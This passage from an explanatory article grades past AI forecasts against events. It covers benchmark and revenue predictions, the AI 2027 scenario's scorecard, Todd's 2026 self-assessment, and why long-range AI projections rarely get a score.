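| RE-Bench, AI research problems (1 = human experts' baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
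| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasts were much more accurate than those from 2021, at least for the benchmarks. Two were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. OpenAI gave the forecasters some help by announcing its o3 model around the time the survey opened, since o3 alone raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%.

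The revenue forecast, like a projection, can be split into a starting figure and a growth rate. The survey gave $4.7 billion as the starting figure, but the part for OpenAI dated from August, and the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. If the median forecaster started from the survey's figure, she expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold. Applied to the correct starting figure, that growth gives about $22 billion. So on a log scale, roughly half of the miss came from old data and the other half from revenue growing 4.8-fold, which hardly anyone expected.

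The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, although three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters. Many of them doubted that models could invent truly new threats and gave too little thought to the easier way to meet the threshold for a higher rating, which was to meaningfully help people with basic training.

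People who expected human-level AI before 2030 did no better or worse on these questions than those who expected it later. People can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree completely about what the scores mean for jobs or research, so a good record of forecasting benchmarks does little to settle that disagreement.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* contains enough numbers and dates for readers to check it against events as they happen. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, which compares the pace of actual progress with the pace in the scenario. If a metric takes two months to reach some value in the scenario and four months in reality, the pace is 50%.

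| Prediction | *AI 2027* | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over the nearest rivals, late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The group averaged the results within categories such as compute and revenue, then combined the categories to get an overall estimate of about 65%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the predictions were about compute, which was mostly on schedule. Either method is defensible, so the overall estimate could have been ten or twenty points higher.

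What *AI 2027* predicted for the time horizon is disputed. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model behind *AI 2027*, but at only 66% of the pace in the chart the forecasters had shared, which contained an error. The speed-up that AI gives to AI research was well behind the prediction, mainly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of its starting level, so it is odd to describe that gap as slow progress.

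The group graded the scenario again in August 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* puts progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Some of the increase comes from the group dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the bad miss on SWE-Bench. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

The largest numerical error was about public opinion. In the scenario, AI becomes a much bigger public concern, but responses to the survey that the AI Futures Project uses to measure this hardly changed, as in the AI Digest results. The group also counts its mid-2026 chapter on China as a miss. In that chapter, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together and makes compute a high priority, which doesn't seem to have happened. However, the predicted gap of about six months between the best American and Chinese models was close to the seven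 months that Epoch AI's capability index implies.

Then in November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's findings at Anthropic implied that the speed-up of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. The speed-up had been one of the scenario's worst misses, and only months earlier its creators had marked the scenario as too optimistic. If METR is right, the scenario had underestimated the speed-up, its most important quantity.

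The forecasters graded their own work and had some discretion over what to include, but they published the spreadsheet and did not grade generously. A scenario is also meant to describe only one possible path, so progress at 75% of its pace isn't a failure in the way it would be for a median forecast.

### Forecasts for 2026

By the autumn of 2026, AI had already passed many forecasts for the end of the year. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored his own forecasts alongside those of experts, superforecasters and the public. In August 2025 he had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most people's forecasts. The best score reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters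 expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was already $100 billion by July.

*AI 2027* also underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He assumed that progress would slow halfway back to its pre-2024 rate, but it didn't. He also thought about benchmark scores in the wrong units. When scores are low, going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so someone who expects the same gain in points each year will predict far too little progress. He and most other forecasters were right, however, that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

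The most striking miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI's AI agents solved one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027.

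*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040. That forecast gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16 because the event happened before 2040, but the score does not reflect that it happened 14 years before the deadline. Organisers can catch this kind of error by asking for a full distribution over dates, or at least for forecasts at several deadlines.

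Todd found that AI company leaders were among the few people who had been too optimistic, and only slightly. Advances they predicted would take six months tended to take six to 18 months. They have commercial reasons for optimism, so their good record during a period of fast progress doesn't mean they would notice a slowdown.

### Why so few long-range AI projections have a score

All the AI forecasts with clear results had lead times of five years or less, and most were for a year or two. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years of their release. Scoring a ten-year forecast requires a measure that will still be meaningful in ten years, and almost no such measures exist for AI.

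Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors forecast is one of the few older projections that anyone can check even in part. Its main known error was about algorithmic progress, one of the drivers in its model. Nobody can check her estimate of how much effective compute transformative AI needs until such AI exists.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted human-level AI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of the essay's major predictions and rates three as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade. The "on track" grades are provisional, since a trend can match a prediction for two years and then diverge from it.

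Newer models are often hard to evaluate because outsiders don't know what the drivers did. Rerunning Whitfill and colleagues' projection would require OpenAI's actual compute for each year, which they had to estimate. The AI Futures Model, which had made the speed-up at Anthropic look very unlikely, poses the same problem. If AI is contributing more to research than the equations allow, the model's response to its drivers was wrong. But *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that experimental compute is a likely cause of Anthropic's acceleration. If the company had more of it than the model assumed, the driver was wrong and the equations may be fine. One of the model's creators had already warned in August that its input data were eight months old.

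The two explanations lead to very different forecasts for 2027. Lifland and colleagues looked for the source of their model's error but reached no firm conclusion.

Readers also cannot use forecasters' short-range records to decide whose long-run forecasts to trust. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on the risks to humanity by 2100. The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030.
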